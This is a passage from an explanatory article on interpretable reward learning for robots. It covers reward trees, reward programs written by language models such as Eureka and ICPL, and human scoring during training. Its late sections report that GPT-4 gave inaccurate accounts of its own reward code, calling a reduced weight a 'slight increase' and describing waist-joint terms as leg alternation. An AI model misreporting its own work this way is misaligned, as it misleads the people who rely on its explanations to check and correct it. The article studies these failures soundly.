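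The algorithm first scores each attempt using a model of comparisons that Louis Thurstone published in 1927, which often behaves much like the Bradley–Terry model. An answer of 50% means two attempts have equal scores, 84% means a gap of 1, and 90% means a gap of about 1.28. A, B and C therefore score −1, 0 and +1. Real answers contradict one another, so the algorithm picks the scores that fit all of them with the smallest squared error. Bewley and Lecue tried Bradley–Terry first, but it gave a few attempts scores far larger than the rest, and a single mistaken answer could rearrange the whole ranking.

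Training needs a reward for every step, and the score of a whole attempt doesn't show which steps earned it. The algorithm simply divides the score equally. Each step of A gets −0.1, each step of B gets 0 and each step of C gets +0.1. The reward at a leaf is the average share of all the steps that reach it:

| Where the cup is | Steps in A | Steps in B | Steps in C | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
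| Within 20 cm of the laptop | 8 | 2 | 0 | −0.080 |
| Within 10 cm of the coaster | 0 | 2 | 6 | +0.075 |
| Anywhere else | 2 | 6 | 4 | +0.017 |

To find these three regions, the algorithm starts with a single leaf that covers every situation. It then tries every threshold on every measurement and keeps the test that makes the shares within each leaf most alike, measured by the sum of their squared distances from the leaf's average. With one leaf, the total is 0.200. Separating the steps near the laptop cuts it to 0.104, while separating the steps near the coaster would cut it only to 0.139, so the laptop test comes first. Adding the coaster test then cuts the total to 0.088. This is the standard way to grow a regression tree, so existing fast software can do it.

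The finished tree has two tests:

- Is the cup within 20 cm of the laptop? If so, the reward is −0.080.
- If not, is it within 10 cm of the coaster? If so, the reward is +0.075, and otherwise +0.017.

Adding up the rewards gives A a return of −0.61, B a return of 0.09 and C a return of 0.52, which matches the person's ranking. The +0.017 is odd, because a cup hanging in the air, far from both the laptop and the coaster, achieves nothing. It earns a small reward because the best attempt spent four steps there and the worst only two. Dividing scores equally rewards whatever good attempts happen to contain, even if it isn't useful.

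The algorithm grows the tree to up to 100 leaves, then prunes it by undoing the splits one at a time, starting with the latest. At each size, it measures the tree's error in predicting the person's answers and adds a penalty of 0.01 per leaf. It keeps the size with the lowest total, so extra leaves, which make the tree longer to read, stay only if they improve the predictions enough. Bewley and Lecue used the same penalty for every task, though they found that the final tree was sometimes quite sensitive to it.

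The last step is to choose which pair of attempts to show next. The algorithm estimates how uncertain each leaf's reward is from the spread of the shares within that leaf. It uses this to calculate an optimistic return for each attempt, two standard deviations above the estimate. In the example, the optimistic returns are 1.27 for C, 0.95 for B and 0.09 for A. Pairs with a high combined optimistic return are the most likely to be chosen, and one member of each pair must have appeared in an earlier comparison. A new attempt is therefore more likely to be paired with C than with A. This helps the tree separate good attempts from very good ones, and it exposes attempts that the tree overrates.

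The algorithm can work with a fixed collection of attempts or collect comparisons while the robot trains. In the second case, each batch of comparisons is larger than the last, because each new attempt can be paired with every earlier one. With 600 comparisons in total, 100 attempts and a batch after every ten attempts, the first batch has 5 comparisons and the last has 115.

### What an hour of comparisons achieved

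Bewley and Lecue tested the algorithm on four simulated tasks:

- Pendulum: swing a pole upright and hold it there.
- LunarLander: land a spacecraft gently on a pad.
- FoodLava: steer through a small maze to some food while avoiding lava.
- RoboCar: drive a car around four obstacles to a goal.

The experiments allowed 600 to 620 comparisons per task, which would take a person about an hour at ten comparisons a minute. The attempts being compared came from an agent that had trained on the true reward. In the first test, a program compared the attempts by their true returns. New agents then trained on the resulting reward trees. They did as well as the original agent in Pendulum and RoboCar, and slightly worse in LunarLander and FoodLava.

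Next, 62 people replaced the simulated judge, each comparing ten pairs of videos per task. Their answers were enough to learn a good reward for Pendulum and LunarLander, where the new agents did only slightly worse than those trained with the simulated judge, but not for FoodLava or RoboCar. The participants had also ranked the tasks by how hard they were to judge, and this ranking predicted which ones would fail.

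The two tests differed in how the trees were built as well as in the use of human judgement. Because the answers arrived over a week from many people, Bewley and Lecue built each tree only once, at the end. The algorithm therefore drew pairs at random instead of choosing informative ones. Bewley and Lecue think updating the trees regularly would probably have improved the results.

In FoodLava, the tree gave a high reward to the entire upper third of the maze, so agents went there but had no reason to continue to the food. This happened because most attempts that reached the upper third had gone on to the food, and equal division gave both parts of the journey the same credit. Learning to reward something that merely accompanied good behaviour is called causal confusion.

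### How the tree exposed the RoboCar fault

In RoboCar, agents sometimes drove to the goal and sometimes ignored it and drove straight ahead. Bewley and Lecue looked for the reason in the reward tree. Its first two tests made sense, giving the highest reward within 1.16 units of the goal and a smaller one within 5.84 units. The tests for greater distances did not make sense, because they penalised the car for leaving a corridor about 3.3 units wide that ran straight ahead from the starting point and, inside the corridor, rewarded it for facing away from the goal.

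Both faults came from the original attempts. The goal appeared in a random place, but the car always started facing right, so it reached goals on the right more easily. Most successful attempts therefore went straight ahead and stayed in the corridor. The tree rewarded facing away from the goal because successful cars often turned away to get around an obstacle, while many unsuccessful ones drove directly at the goal and were stuck against an obstacle for a long time. Far from the goal, a car that faced it was therefore more likely to be failing. A test for contact with obstacles would have captured the real problem, but the algorithm did not choose one.

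Bewley and Lecue also used the leaves to follow the training. They counted how many steps the car spent in each leaf and found that by attempt 50 it had learned to avoid the penalties for leaving the corridor. From then on it explored little and mostly earned moderate rewards. They also compared two late attempts, both among the top 10% by learned reward. In one, the car earned its reward close to the goal, while in the other it drove straight ahead with the goal behind it. The two attempts looked equally good by total reward, and only the breakdown by leaf showed the difference.

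This is good evidence that a reward tree can reveal a fault and its cause, but weaker evidence that the people who give feedback could find the fault themselves. Bewley and Lecue, who had built the task, made the diagnosis after training had failed. The 62 participants compared videos and never saw a tree. Bewley and Lecue suggest two remedies, a better-balanced set of attempts or feedback during training, but they did not test whether someone could repair the tree by editing it.

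### Fixing the reward too early

In FoodLava and LunarLander, one of the researchers gave comparisons during training. The algorithm collected them over the first 100 attempts and then froze the tree, while the agent kept training. The agent soon earned a high learned reward, but its true reward gradually fell after the freeze.

Both trees gave high rewards to too broad a range of states. In FoodLava, the region with the highest reward extended beyond the food, and the agent sometimes stopped just outside it. In LunarLander, the tree gave a high reward for being close to the ground at any speed, so the spacecraft came down fast and crashed.

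The researchers then ran both tasks again and spread the same number of comparisons over more of the training:

| Task | Attempts in total | Tree frozen after, first run | Tree frozen after, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoodLava | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| LunarLander | 200 | 100 | 190 |

In the second runs, the agents performed almost as well as the one trained on the true reward. The high-reward region in FoodLava now fitted inside the food area. The LunarLander tree rewarded slow descent and penalised falling faster than 0.55 units, so the spacecraft slowed as it approached the ground.

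A loose reward does little harm while the agent is clumsy, because moving roughly towards the food is an improvement. It becomes a problem when the agent is good enough to collect the reward without finishing the task, and by then the person may have used up the comparisons. Plots of the leaves made the looseness easy to see, but the person corrected it by comparing new videos. The experiment is more direct evidence for continued feedback than for reading the tree. With one person and one run of each kind per task, it can't show how large the benefit usually is.

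### The measured price of readability

Bewley and colleagues' 2022 study, *Reward Learning with Trees*, used a simulated jet to test trees against neural networks trained on the same comparisons, which none of the tests above did. In the Follow task, the jet turns to fly in formation with a second aircraft. In Chase, it pursues an aircraft that turns at random, and in Land it approaches a runway.

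The comparisons came from a simulated judge, a program that always preferred the attempt with the higher true return. It gave 1,000 answers about 200 attempts, and the researchers repeated each experiment ten times. They also changed the rule for growing trees to pick the test that most reduces the number of comparisons the tree gets wrong. After every attempt the algorithm regrows the tree from a single leaf, because continuing from the existing tree had kept poor early choices in place.

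To measure the cost of learning a reward, they calculated a regret ratio:

regret ratio = (return with true reward − return with learned reward) / (return with true reward − return of random actions)

All three returns use the true reward. Suppose an aircraft trained on the true reward scores −100, one that acts at random scores −600 and one trained on a learned reward scores −160. The learned reward has cost 60 of the 500 points that training could gain, so the ratio is 0.12. A ratio of 0 means no loss and a ratio of 1 means no better than random. The medians were:

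| Task | Neural network | Tree, new rule | Tree, original rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

With the new rule, trees of about 20 leaves achieved 4 to 12 percentage points less of the possible gain than neural networks did. The negative ratio for Chase means aircraft trained on the network's reward did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave more guidance along the way.

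Follow had the simplest true reward and the largest gap. Its reward is a weighted sum of the distance to the other aircraft, the speed of approach and the difference in tilt. A tree gives the same reward to everything in a leaf, so it can only approximate a smooth slope in steps. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the gap shrinks as the true reward becomes less linear, but they say this needs more tests. If they are right, part of the gap comes from choosing the wrong readable form. A weighted sum with three terms could have matched the Follow reward exactly and would have been easier to read than a tree with 20 leaves.

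The ratios also varied between repeats. The best of the ten trees had a ratio of 0.057 for Follow, −0.011 for Chase and 0.011 for Land. With a real person, however, there would be no true reward to pick out the best tree by. A ratio can make a difference look larger than it does in flight, though. The paths flown with the best Follow tree were almost indistinguishable by eye from those flown with the network.

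Trees also predicted the judge's answers more accurately than networks did on Follow and Land, but the aircraft trained with trees flew worse, so a reward that matches more of a person's comparisons can still be worse for training.

The researchers also made the judge answer some questions wrongly or give more weight to the end of an attempt, since a perfect judge is unrealistic. Performance held up until about 20% of the answers were wrong, and it dropped little with only a quarter of the data. Trees performed at least as well as networks under these conditions. The tests did not cover a judge who overlooks the same feature every time, as the coffee robot's user overlooked its closeness to the person.

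Bewley and colleagues then examined the best Chase tree, which had 17 leaves. The true reward for Chase favours staying 20 units from the other aircraft and heavily penalises flying below an altitude of 50. The tree got the altitude limit right, and aircraft trained on it broke the limit in only 8 of 500 flights. But its lowest distance threshold was 43.3, so it couldn't distinguish the ideal distance from one twice as great. The tree also tested features that the true reward ignores. One leaf gave a high reward for being more than 73 units away, and the researchers traced it to a single step in one otherwise excellent flight.

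They could trace correct rules in the same way. In 49 comparisons, one flight had gone below the altitude limit and the other had visited the neighbouring leaf above it, and the judge always preferred the flight that stayed above. A person who doubts the altitude rule can look up these answers. Despite its errors, this tree was the best of the ten, and aircraft trained on it did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, so it would have been a mistake to reject the tree after reading it.

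In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) report the same regret ratios but propose a new use for the tree: scoring human pilots and explaining the scores. For example, it could tell a trainee that a flight earned more and more reward for 16 seconds as it closed the distance, then lost it by dropping below the safe altitude. Engineers with aerospace simulation experience helped choose the 30 measurements available to the tree, such as altitude, roll and g-force. Real pilots had still not given any comparisons. The researchers recommend collecting these next and suggest learning a separate tree for each expert to make disagreements between them visible.

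### Trees trained like neural networks

The algorithms described so far search for one test at a time and never revise earlier ones. Training a neural network adjusts all its weights together, through repeated small changes that reduce its error. An ordinary tree can't be trained this way, because a tiny change to a threshold usually changes nothing and occasionally sends a step to a different leaf. In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown (2023) avoid this problem by using differentiable decision trees, which replace each yes-or-no test with a probability.

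The simplest version of a test takes a weighted sum of all the inputs x, adds a constant b and turns the result into the probability of going left:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

Every situation then reaches every leaf with some probability, and the reward is the average of the leaf rewards, weighted by those probabilities. Small changes to the tree's weights cause small changes in the reward, so the whole tree can be trained at once from comparisons using the Bradley–Terry formula.

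After training, there are two ways to use the tree. The soft output keeps the weighted average. The hard output uses only the leaf with the highest probability. Suppose a tree for balancing a pole has a single test, which calculates 7 minus the tilt in degrees, and two leaves worth 1 and 0:

| Tilt of the pole | Probability of the leaf worth 1 | Soft reward | Hard reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 88% | 0.88 | 1 |
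| 6.5° | 62% | 0.62 | 1 |
| 8° | 27% | 0.27 | 0 |

The soft reward rises as the pole gets closer to upright, so it guides the learner at every angle. The hard reward changes only at 7°, but a person can explain it in one sentence. With several tests and many inputs, a soft reward mixes numbers from every leaf, so nobody can trace it to a few decisions.

Kalra and Brown first tried their trees on CartPole, in which a cart moves along a track to keep a pole balanced. The true reward was 1 for each step in which the pole was within 12° of upright and the cart was within 2.4 units of the centre. A simulated judge compared attempts made with random movements. The pole usually fell long before the cart got near the end of the track, so the comparisons contained almost no information about the limit on the cart's position.

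The researchers trained policies on a tree with four leaves, on a neural network and on the true reward. They tested these policies from the normal starting position and from the edge of the permitted track. The highest possible score was 200:

| Reward used for training | Normal start | Start at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 200.0 | 172.0 |
| Tree, hard output | 200.0 | 7.7 |
| Tree, soft output | 190.9 | 8.8 |
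| Neural network | 156.3 | 20.7 |

The policy trained on the tree's hard output performed perfectly from the normal start, and nothing in its behaviour suggested a fault. Kalra and Brown call this "silent misalignment". The fault was visible in the tree before any policy was trained on it. Maps of the tree's three tests showed that the route to a leaf depended mostly on the angle of the pole, with no boundary at 2.4 units. The neural network had the same fault, but the researchers could discover it only by training a policy and testing that policy in an unusual position.

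However, a reader can't find a missing rule from the tree alone. Most readers would be suspicious of the strange rule in the RoboCar tree. The rules in the CartPole tree were all sensible, so a reader would notice that one was missing only if they already knew that the cart's position should matter.

### Soft outputs and image inputs

Kalra and Brown also applied their trees to images. In one set of tasks, an agent moves around a grid where each cell shows a handwritten digit, and the value of the digit is the hidden reward. With the digits 0 to 3, a four-leaf tree led to 98% of the best possible return with soft outputs and 95% with hard outputs, while a neural network led to 99.5%. With all ten digits and a 16-leaf tree, the figures were 97%, 93% and 98%, respectively.

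The smaller tree was readable. For instance, heatmaps showed that one test separated 1s from 2s by detecting a vertical stroke. The researchers found the 16-leaf tree hard to interpret, although it was about the same size as the aircraft trees. Each test in an aircraft tree compares one named measurement with a threshold, whereas each test in an image tree combines hundreds of pixels, and a person has to guess what it detects. Bewley, Lawry and Richards avoided differentiable trees for this reason.

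On two Atari games, Breakout and Beam Rider, the conflict between training and reading became sharper. The table gives the average score after leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, with the better of two tree versions in each case:

| Game | Tree, hard output | Tree, soft output | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 16.6 | 29.3 | 48.9 |
| Beam Rider | 64.1 | 94.9 | 254.9 |

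The readable version scored about a third as much as the network in Breakout and a quarter as much in Beam Rider. Kalra and Brown suspect that hard outputs change too rarely to guide training. If so, a success-only reward is slow to learn from for the same reason.

To interpret these trees, the researchers looked at the game screens that each test sent most strongly to the left or right. In Breakout, the tree rewarded screens with many missing bricks but showed no sign of detecting when the ball hits one. In Beam Rider, it gave a high reward when a shot was about to hit an enemy ship and none when the ship exploded in a yellow flash. The screen also flashes yellow when the player loses a life, and the tree apparently did not distinguish the two events. Agents trained on the tree's reward hid at one side of the screen and never fired. Agents trained on the neural network's reward did the same,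 but only the tree had shown signs of the problem before training.

### Cameras and physical robots

All these trees worked in simulation, where software supplies exact distances and speeds or a clean game screen. Reward trees do not seem to have moved to physical robots. In 2025, Saulières still described Bewley and Lecue's 2022 algorithm as the example of a binary reward tree. The October 2026 survey *Physical AI* groups robot rewards into functions of measured quantities, judgements fitted to examples, and scores or code from pretrained models. Its examples include weighted sums, success classifiers and reward models trained on comparisons, but no reward trees.

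The main obstacle is that a readable test needs a named measurement, but a camera supplies only pixels. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) learns rewards from images of real robots by first passing them through a pretrained network, which condenses each image into a list of numbers. A tree could test whether the 212th number is above 0.3, but no reader would know what that number measures.

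*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design* (Bukharin et al., 2025) uses a readable decision tree to produce the comparisons. The method ranks several feedback signals by importance and builds the tree from that ranking to decide which of two trajectories is better. It then trains a reward model on those decisions. People can read the ranking, but the agent trains on the separate reward model.

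Research on policies has come closer to solving the problem of camera input. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier tree methods needed hand-made features or structured inputs, and uses models that handle both images and text to remove this limit. In *ConceptTree*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on a physical robot arm with four long tasks, including brewing coffee. A language model listed concepts that matter for each task, such as whether an object is inside a container. A vision-language model then labelled training images with these concepts, and a smaller model learned to recognise them from camera images. A decision tree used the recognised concepts to choose the robot's next skill. When the robot chose wrongly, the researchers could correct the choice without retraining by finding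 the misjudged concept and changing its value.

This tree is part of the policy and does not calculate a reward. A reward tree could test the same concepts, but errors in recognising them might do more harm. A misread image in a policy leads to a wrong choice at that moment, whereas training on a reward with the same weakness would favour any behaviour that makes the camera model detect a full cup where there is none. *Physical AI* warns about this with learned rewards in general, because a model that is accurate on existing recordings may fail in the new situations that training leads the robot into.

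## Reward code written by language models and revised by people

Unlike a reward tree, a short computer program can combine measurements in any formula, and its author can name each term. Experts used to write all of these programs by hand, but since 2023 language models have written some of them. A person who dislikes the robot's behaviour can ask in ordinary words for a new version of the program, or pick the best of several videos of the robot.

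### How Eureka writes a reward

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had the language model GPT-4 write rewards for simulated robots. Each round has five steps:

1. GPT-4 receives a short description of the task, such as making a humanoid run as fast as possible, and the simulator code that lists the available variables.
2. It writes 16 reward programs.
3. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each program that runs without errors.
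4. The true reward scores the policies, and software records how each term of each program changed during training.
5. GPT-4 receives the best program with its score and these records, and writes 16 new ones.

The researchers ran five searches per task, each lasting five rounds, so one task could require training 400 policies. When GPT-4 received only the scores, without the term-by-term records, average performance on one set of tasks fell by 28.6%.

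Eureka was tested on 29 tasks with ten kinds of robot, including four-legged robots and pairs of hands. On 83% of the tasks, its rewards outperformed those written by the experts who designed the tasks, and the average improvement was 52%. The training settings had been tuned for the experts' rewards, so they did not favour Eureka. However, the search relied on a true reward to pick the best program in each round, and someone with a new task may not have one.

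Eureka can also start from a reward that a person has written. In one task, two robot hands had to pour water from a kettle into a bucket. The expert's reward led to an 11% success rate, which rose to 91% after one round of revision. The revised reward used the same distances as the original but scaled and weighted them differently. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are less skilled at combining them.

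In another experiment, a person's comments replaced the automatic records, and GPT-4 wrote one program per round. The first program made a humanoid move forward in squat jumps, so the person asked for running. The next produced a "duck walk" with a low torso, and the third made the robot hop on one foot. GPT-4's fourth program left out an earlier penalty for a low torso, and the person asked GPT-4 to restore it. Twenty people later compared the final gait with the best one from the automatic search, and a large majority preferred the final gait, although it was slower.

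This is a direct example of someone reading a reward function, finding a fault and correcting it. That person was probably one of the researchers, though, and the fault was a missing line in a program of about a dozen terms.

### Choosing the best and worst videos

*ICPL* (In-Context Preference Learning; Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) removed the need for a true reward. In each round, a language model writes six reward programs, and a person watches a video of the policy trained on each and picks the best and the worst. The model then receives both programs, the records of their terms and a description of how the best programs have changed between rounds, and writes six more.

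Yu and colleagues measure human effort by the number of comparisons. Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons and finding the worst of the other five takes four, so five rounds take 45. Choosing the overall winner takes four more, for a total of 49.

They compared this with three methods that train a neural reward model on comparisons, using a simulated judge. Volunteers then repeated some of the tasks with the new method. The table shows the best neural method in each case. The scores are running speed for the first two tasks and the number of target orientations reached in a row for the two hands:

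| Task | Neural model, 49 comparisons | Neural model, 15,000 comparisons | Programs without feedback | ICPL, simulated judge | ICPL, volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged "ant" | 5.99 | 8.54 | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
| Humanoid | 3.67 | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| Shadow Hand | 0.26 | 0.32 | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| Allegro Hand | 0.20 | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |

With 49 comparisons, the method did better on these tasks than neural reward models with 15,000. Yu and colleagues say it reduced human effort by a factor of 30 or more. But most of the advantage came from information the language model already had. It received a description of the task and the names of the variables, while the neural models had to learn the goal from comparisons alone. Even without feedback between rounds, the language model's programs beat the neural models on all four tasks.

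The volunteers' choices improved the results much less than the simulated judge's did. On the humanoid task, they added only 0.08 to the score without feedback, far less than the variation between experiments. This comparison somewhat understates their contribution, because the experiments without feedback used the true reward to select the best program, whereas the volunteers had to select it by eye.

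The humanoid task was hard to judge because the robots ran in different directions. In one volunteer's first round, the six policies had true scores of 0.59, 2.74, 4.52, 0.19, 2.52 and 5.94. The volunteer ruled out the two robots that mostly spun and correctly judged two others to be slow, but then chose the slower of the remaining two, which scored 4.52. In the fourth round the volunteer again missed the fastest robot, choosing one that scored 6.36 over one that scored 6.81. The chosen scores still rose from 4.52 to 6.98 over five rounds, because avoiding bad programs was enough to make progress. Yu and colleagues left out a task in which a robot dog follows changing speed commands, because people could not tell from a video whether it was following them.

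People were more useful when the goal had no obvious formula. For the task of jumping "like a real human", robots trained with the programs often lifted one leg and pushed off with the other. This got them off the ground, so it would have passed on a simple height score. A volunteer instead chose a robot that tried to jump with both legs and failed to leave the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before jumping. Of 20 other people, 17 preferred this jump to the best one produced without feedback.

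The method requires little of a person's attention but a lot of time. Each round requires new training, so volunteers waited several hours between choices and an experiment took two to three days. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) describes a faster alternative in which a language model rewrites the robot's control program directly after each trial. This avoids reinforcement learning, but peak performance is lower on tasks that benefit from large-scale training.

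### Physical robots and automatic judges

Eureka and ICPL worked only in simulation. *DrEureka* (2024) extended the approach to real robots by having the language model also choose how much to vary the simulator's physical properties, so that the policy can cope with differences between the simulated robot and the real one. The researchers used it to train a four-legged robot to balance and walk on a yoga ball. *Text2Touch* (2025) applied the approach to a robot hand that turns objects using touch. The language model had more than 70 variables to choose from when writing the reward, compared with about ten in Eureka's examples, and listing them all in the instructions greatly reduced code failures.

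In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) replaced the human critic with a model that analyzes videos. Their system keeps every program, its policy and the video model's criticism in a branching record, so it can return to an earlier program when a revision makes things worse. Accuracy on three difficult gaits fell from 51% to 11% without this record, and to 2% when the video criticism was also removed.

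The researchers tested a trot on a physical Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, with seven or eight trials for each controller. The trot's rhythm was more regular than with the manufacturer's controller or a policy trained on an expert's reward, and diagonal pairs of legs kept a more consistent relationship. The manufacturer's controller was better at moving the paired legs at exactly the same time. These trials show that a reward written by a language model can produce a good gait on a real robot, but not that people can read the reward, because the study's human raters saw only videos of simulated robots. The raters preferred ROOT's behaviour to that of earlier methods in 51% to 63% of comparisons.

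Automatic judges can be wrong too. In simulation, a panel of video models rated another method's trot 3.94 out of 5, but the trot scored 0% on a measure that multiplied survival, speed, leg coordination and smoothness.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six methods, including Eureka, using the same amount of policy training for each. REvolve performed best overall. It was designed to use human choices, but the benchmark ran a version that uses scores instead. Two of the researchers then rated videos of the trained robots. Their ratings of whether a robot had completed its task correlated strongly with the benchmark scores for a robot arm on a table (0.78), but weakly for robots assisting patients (0.36) and for humanoids (0.26). The researchers point out that force and speed are hard to see. In one high-scoring attempt at scratching a patient's itch, the robot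 pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Someone reading the reward could at least check whether it limited force.

### Reading a short program

Ma and colleagues print a program that GPT-4 wrote for a simulated hand turning an object to a target orientation. With simpler names, it amounts to this:

```
closeness = exp(-20 * mismatch)

if spin > 5:
    penalty = exp(-10 * (spin - 5))
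else:
    penalty = 0

reward = closeness - penalty
```

Here "mismatch" is 0 when the object has the target orientation, and "spin" is how fast the object is turning. A non-programmer could learn from this that the hand should turn the object to the target orientation and is meant to avoid spinning it too fast. The program has no term for motor effort or for dropping the object, and a reader who cares about either could ask for one.

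The penalty does not work as its name suggests, however. GPT-4's explanation described it as a penalty for large spin speeds, but the formula gives these values:

| Spin speed | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 4.9 | 0 |
| 5.01 | 0.90 |
| 5.1 | 0.37 |
| 5.5 | 0.007 |
| 6 | 0.00005 |

The penalty is almost zero for an object spinning at 6 but nearly a full point for one spinning at 5.01. Above the threshold, the reward therefore favours faster spinning. The mistake did not show in the score, which rose from 9.29 in the previous round to 10.43.

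The program therefore passes only part of the readability test. Anyone with a calculator can compute the reward, and the terms have clear names, though no units. But a reader who relies on the names will rank two fast-spinning trajectories incorrectly. This is partly because the instructions given to GPT-4 suggested putting terms inside exponentials, each with its own scaling constant called a "temperature". The exponentials keep the terms in a convenient range for training, but a reader has to work out what each one does.

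### What builds up over the rounds

The program that the humanoid volunteer chose in the fifth round has five terms. The last column gives the size of each term at a speed of 5, or its largest possible size if it does not depend on speed:

| Term | Formula | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | exp(speed / 1.1) − 1 | 93 |
| Upright posture | 0.5 × (exp(uprightness / 0.65) − 1) | 1.8 |
| Force penalty | −0.02 × exp(−force / 0.25) | 0.02 |
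| Unnatural pose penalty | −0.02 × exp(−joint angles / 0.3) | 0.02 |
| Action penalty | −0.02 × exp(−action size / 0.3) | 0.02 |

The three penalties have the wrong sign. A robot that uses no force loses 0.02 points, and one that uses a lot of force loses almost nothing. Yu and colleagues describe these terms as penalising excessive force, extreme joint angles and large actions. The mistake did little harm because the penalties are small. The program in effect rewards speed, with a small bonus for staying upright.

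The language model kept adjusting the penalties over five rounds, even though force had never mattered. In the fourth round it lowered their weights from 0.02 to 0.015, but a comment in the code called this a "slight increase". Someone following the revisions would have thought that force was becoming more important.

Another humanoid program from the same study sets a "target velocity" of 5 and rewards the robot for staying close to it, but also adds a term proportional to exp(speed − 5), which keeps growing above the target. In the final version, speeding up from 5 to 8 gains 13.4 points from this term and loses less than 0.1 for missing the target. The trained robot ran at 8.2, although most readers of the program would expect it to run at 5.

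Thresholds add another difficulty because the order of the lines can matter. In the third program of Eureka's experiment with comments, one line sets the whole reward to −1 if the humanoid's torso is below a height of 1. The next lines add the torso's height to the reward. At a height of 0.9, the robot gets −0.1 instead of −1, so most of the penalty disappears, which a reader can see only by reading the two instructions together.

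According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, most of these programs are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the numbers. Returning readers therefore don't have to learn a new set of terms each time, but the numbers are the hardest part to interpret. *EvoNav* (2026), which evolves rewards for robot navigation, presents code as interpretable because each component has an explicit definition. Its revisions can also change the form of the formulas and the weighting schedules, which require a reader to know when a term counts as well as what it measures.

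*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) reaches a similar view of reward programs in general. They are relatively easy to interpret and modify, but if the available variables miss something important, the code can be precise and still reward the wrong behaviour. (Language models can also propose changes to the list of features itself.)

One possible remedy is to stop language models from choosing the numbers. In *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026), language models propose rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how measurements change over time. The software then uses expert trajectories to set the numbers in the rules and discards rules that the experts consistently break. The reward measures how well the robot satisfies the remaining rules. A reader can trace each number to expert behaviour. The researchers have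 tested the method only in simulation.

### Can the model explain its own code?

People can ask a language model to explain reward code in plain words or write a simpler version, but the published examples give reasons for caution. In the fourth program of Eureka's experiment with comments, GPT-4 wrote that it could increase the reward for an upright torso, but it left the weight at 2 and did not mention that two terms for torso height were gone.

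The same experiment contains a more serious error. After the request for running, GPT-4 added a term that it described as a reward for alternating leg movements. The term compares entries 12 and 13 in the simulator's list of measurements, which are the positions of the humanoid's first two joints. Yu and colleagues' code for the same humanoid shows that both joints are in the waist. The penalty for having both feet off the ground also uses forces at the waist. After training, the person remarked that the legs were alternating, so someone comparing GPT-4's explanation with the video would have had no reason to doubt the explanation.

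Ma and colleagues used a 2023 model in their experiments, and Yu and colleagues' volunteers worked with GPT-4o, released in 2024. Today's models are far better at checking code and would probably catch many of these errors. But neither team measured how often the explanations were accurate, and people who cannot check the code themselves can miss a mistake in it when the explanation is fluent.

Running the program is a safer way to understand it. Software can calculate the reward for a few situations the reader chooses, such as an object spinning at 4, 6 and 8, and show the results in a table. This would expose the faulty spin penalty without anyone reading the formula. The software can also test a proposed simplification. For example, deleting the three penalties from the volunteer's final program would leave the reader two terms to understand instead of five. The deletion changes the reward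 by at most 0.06 per step, and the software could confirm on recorded trajectories that their ranking stays almost the same.

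## Scores, corrections and takeovers during training

The people who guided Eureka and ICPL commented between training runs. A person can also respond while the robot is still learning, by scoring what it has just done, pushing its arm, taking over the controls or leaving it alone. Each signal supports some conclusions about what the person wants and leaves others open:

| Signal | What the learner can conclude | What stays open |
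|---|---|---|
| Score | the recent behaviour was good or bad | which part of it, and compared with what |
| Push on the arm | the trajectory should have gone more this way | which feature the person was correcting |
| Takeover | the robot was in trouble, and these actions are a way out | what the trouble was |
| Silence | perhaps that the behaviour was good enough | whether the person was watching |

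### What people mean by a score

A score looks like a reward, so some early systems trained the learner to maximize the points people gave it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) tested whether people use scores as rewards. They asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot to bake a cake by sending it scores between −1 and 1. Participants could click on an object to show that a score was about it, but the algorithm ignored these clicks and applied every score to the whole situation.

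The instructions described the scores as feedback, but many participants used them to give directions. Fifteen of the 18 scored an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf, which makes sense only as a hint about what to pick up next. On average, 69.8% of participants' scores were positive, and most participants gave mostly positive scores even in the first quarter of training, well before the robot was behaving correctly. Although the algorithm misinterpreted much of their input, all but one participant eventually taught the robot the task.

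Treating scores as reward can also create loops like the one that trapped the simulated bicycle, for example if a person praises each step towards the goal and ignores steps back. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, proposed a method called TAMER that avoids such loops. It learns to predict the trainer's score for each action, and the robot takes the action with the highest prediction. It does not add up future scores, because it assumes that the trainer has already considered the consequences. The predictor is a kind of reward model, and a designer could make it readable, for example as a tree. A reader could then see which actions the trainer approves of, but would still have to guess the trainer's goal.

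### Scores that depend on how the robot usually behaves

TAMER assumes that a given action in a given situation deserves the same score throughout training. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that people don't score that way. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. Participants gave each step a score from −50 to 50. In the first two rounds the dog walked through the green squares ("bad"), took a safe but roundabout route ("alright") or took the best route ("good"). In the third round every dog took the roundabout route, and the researchers compared the scores for its first step:

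| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

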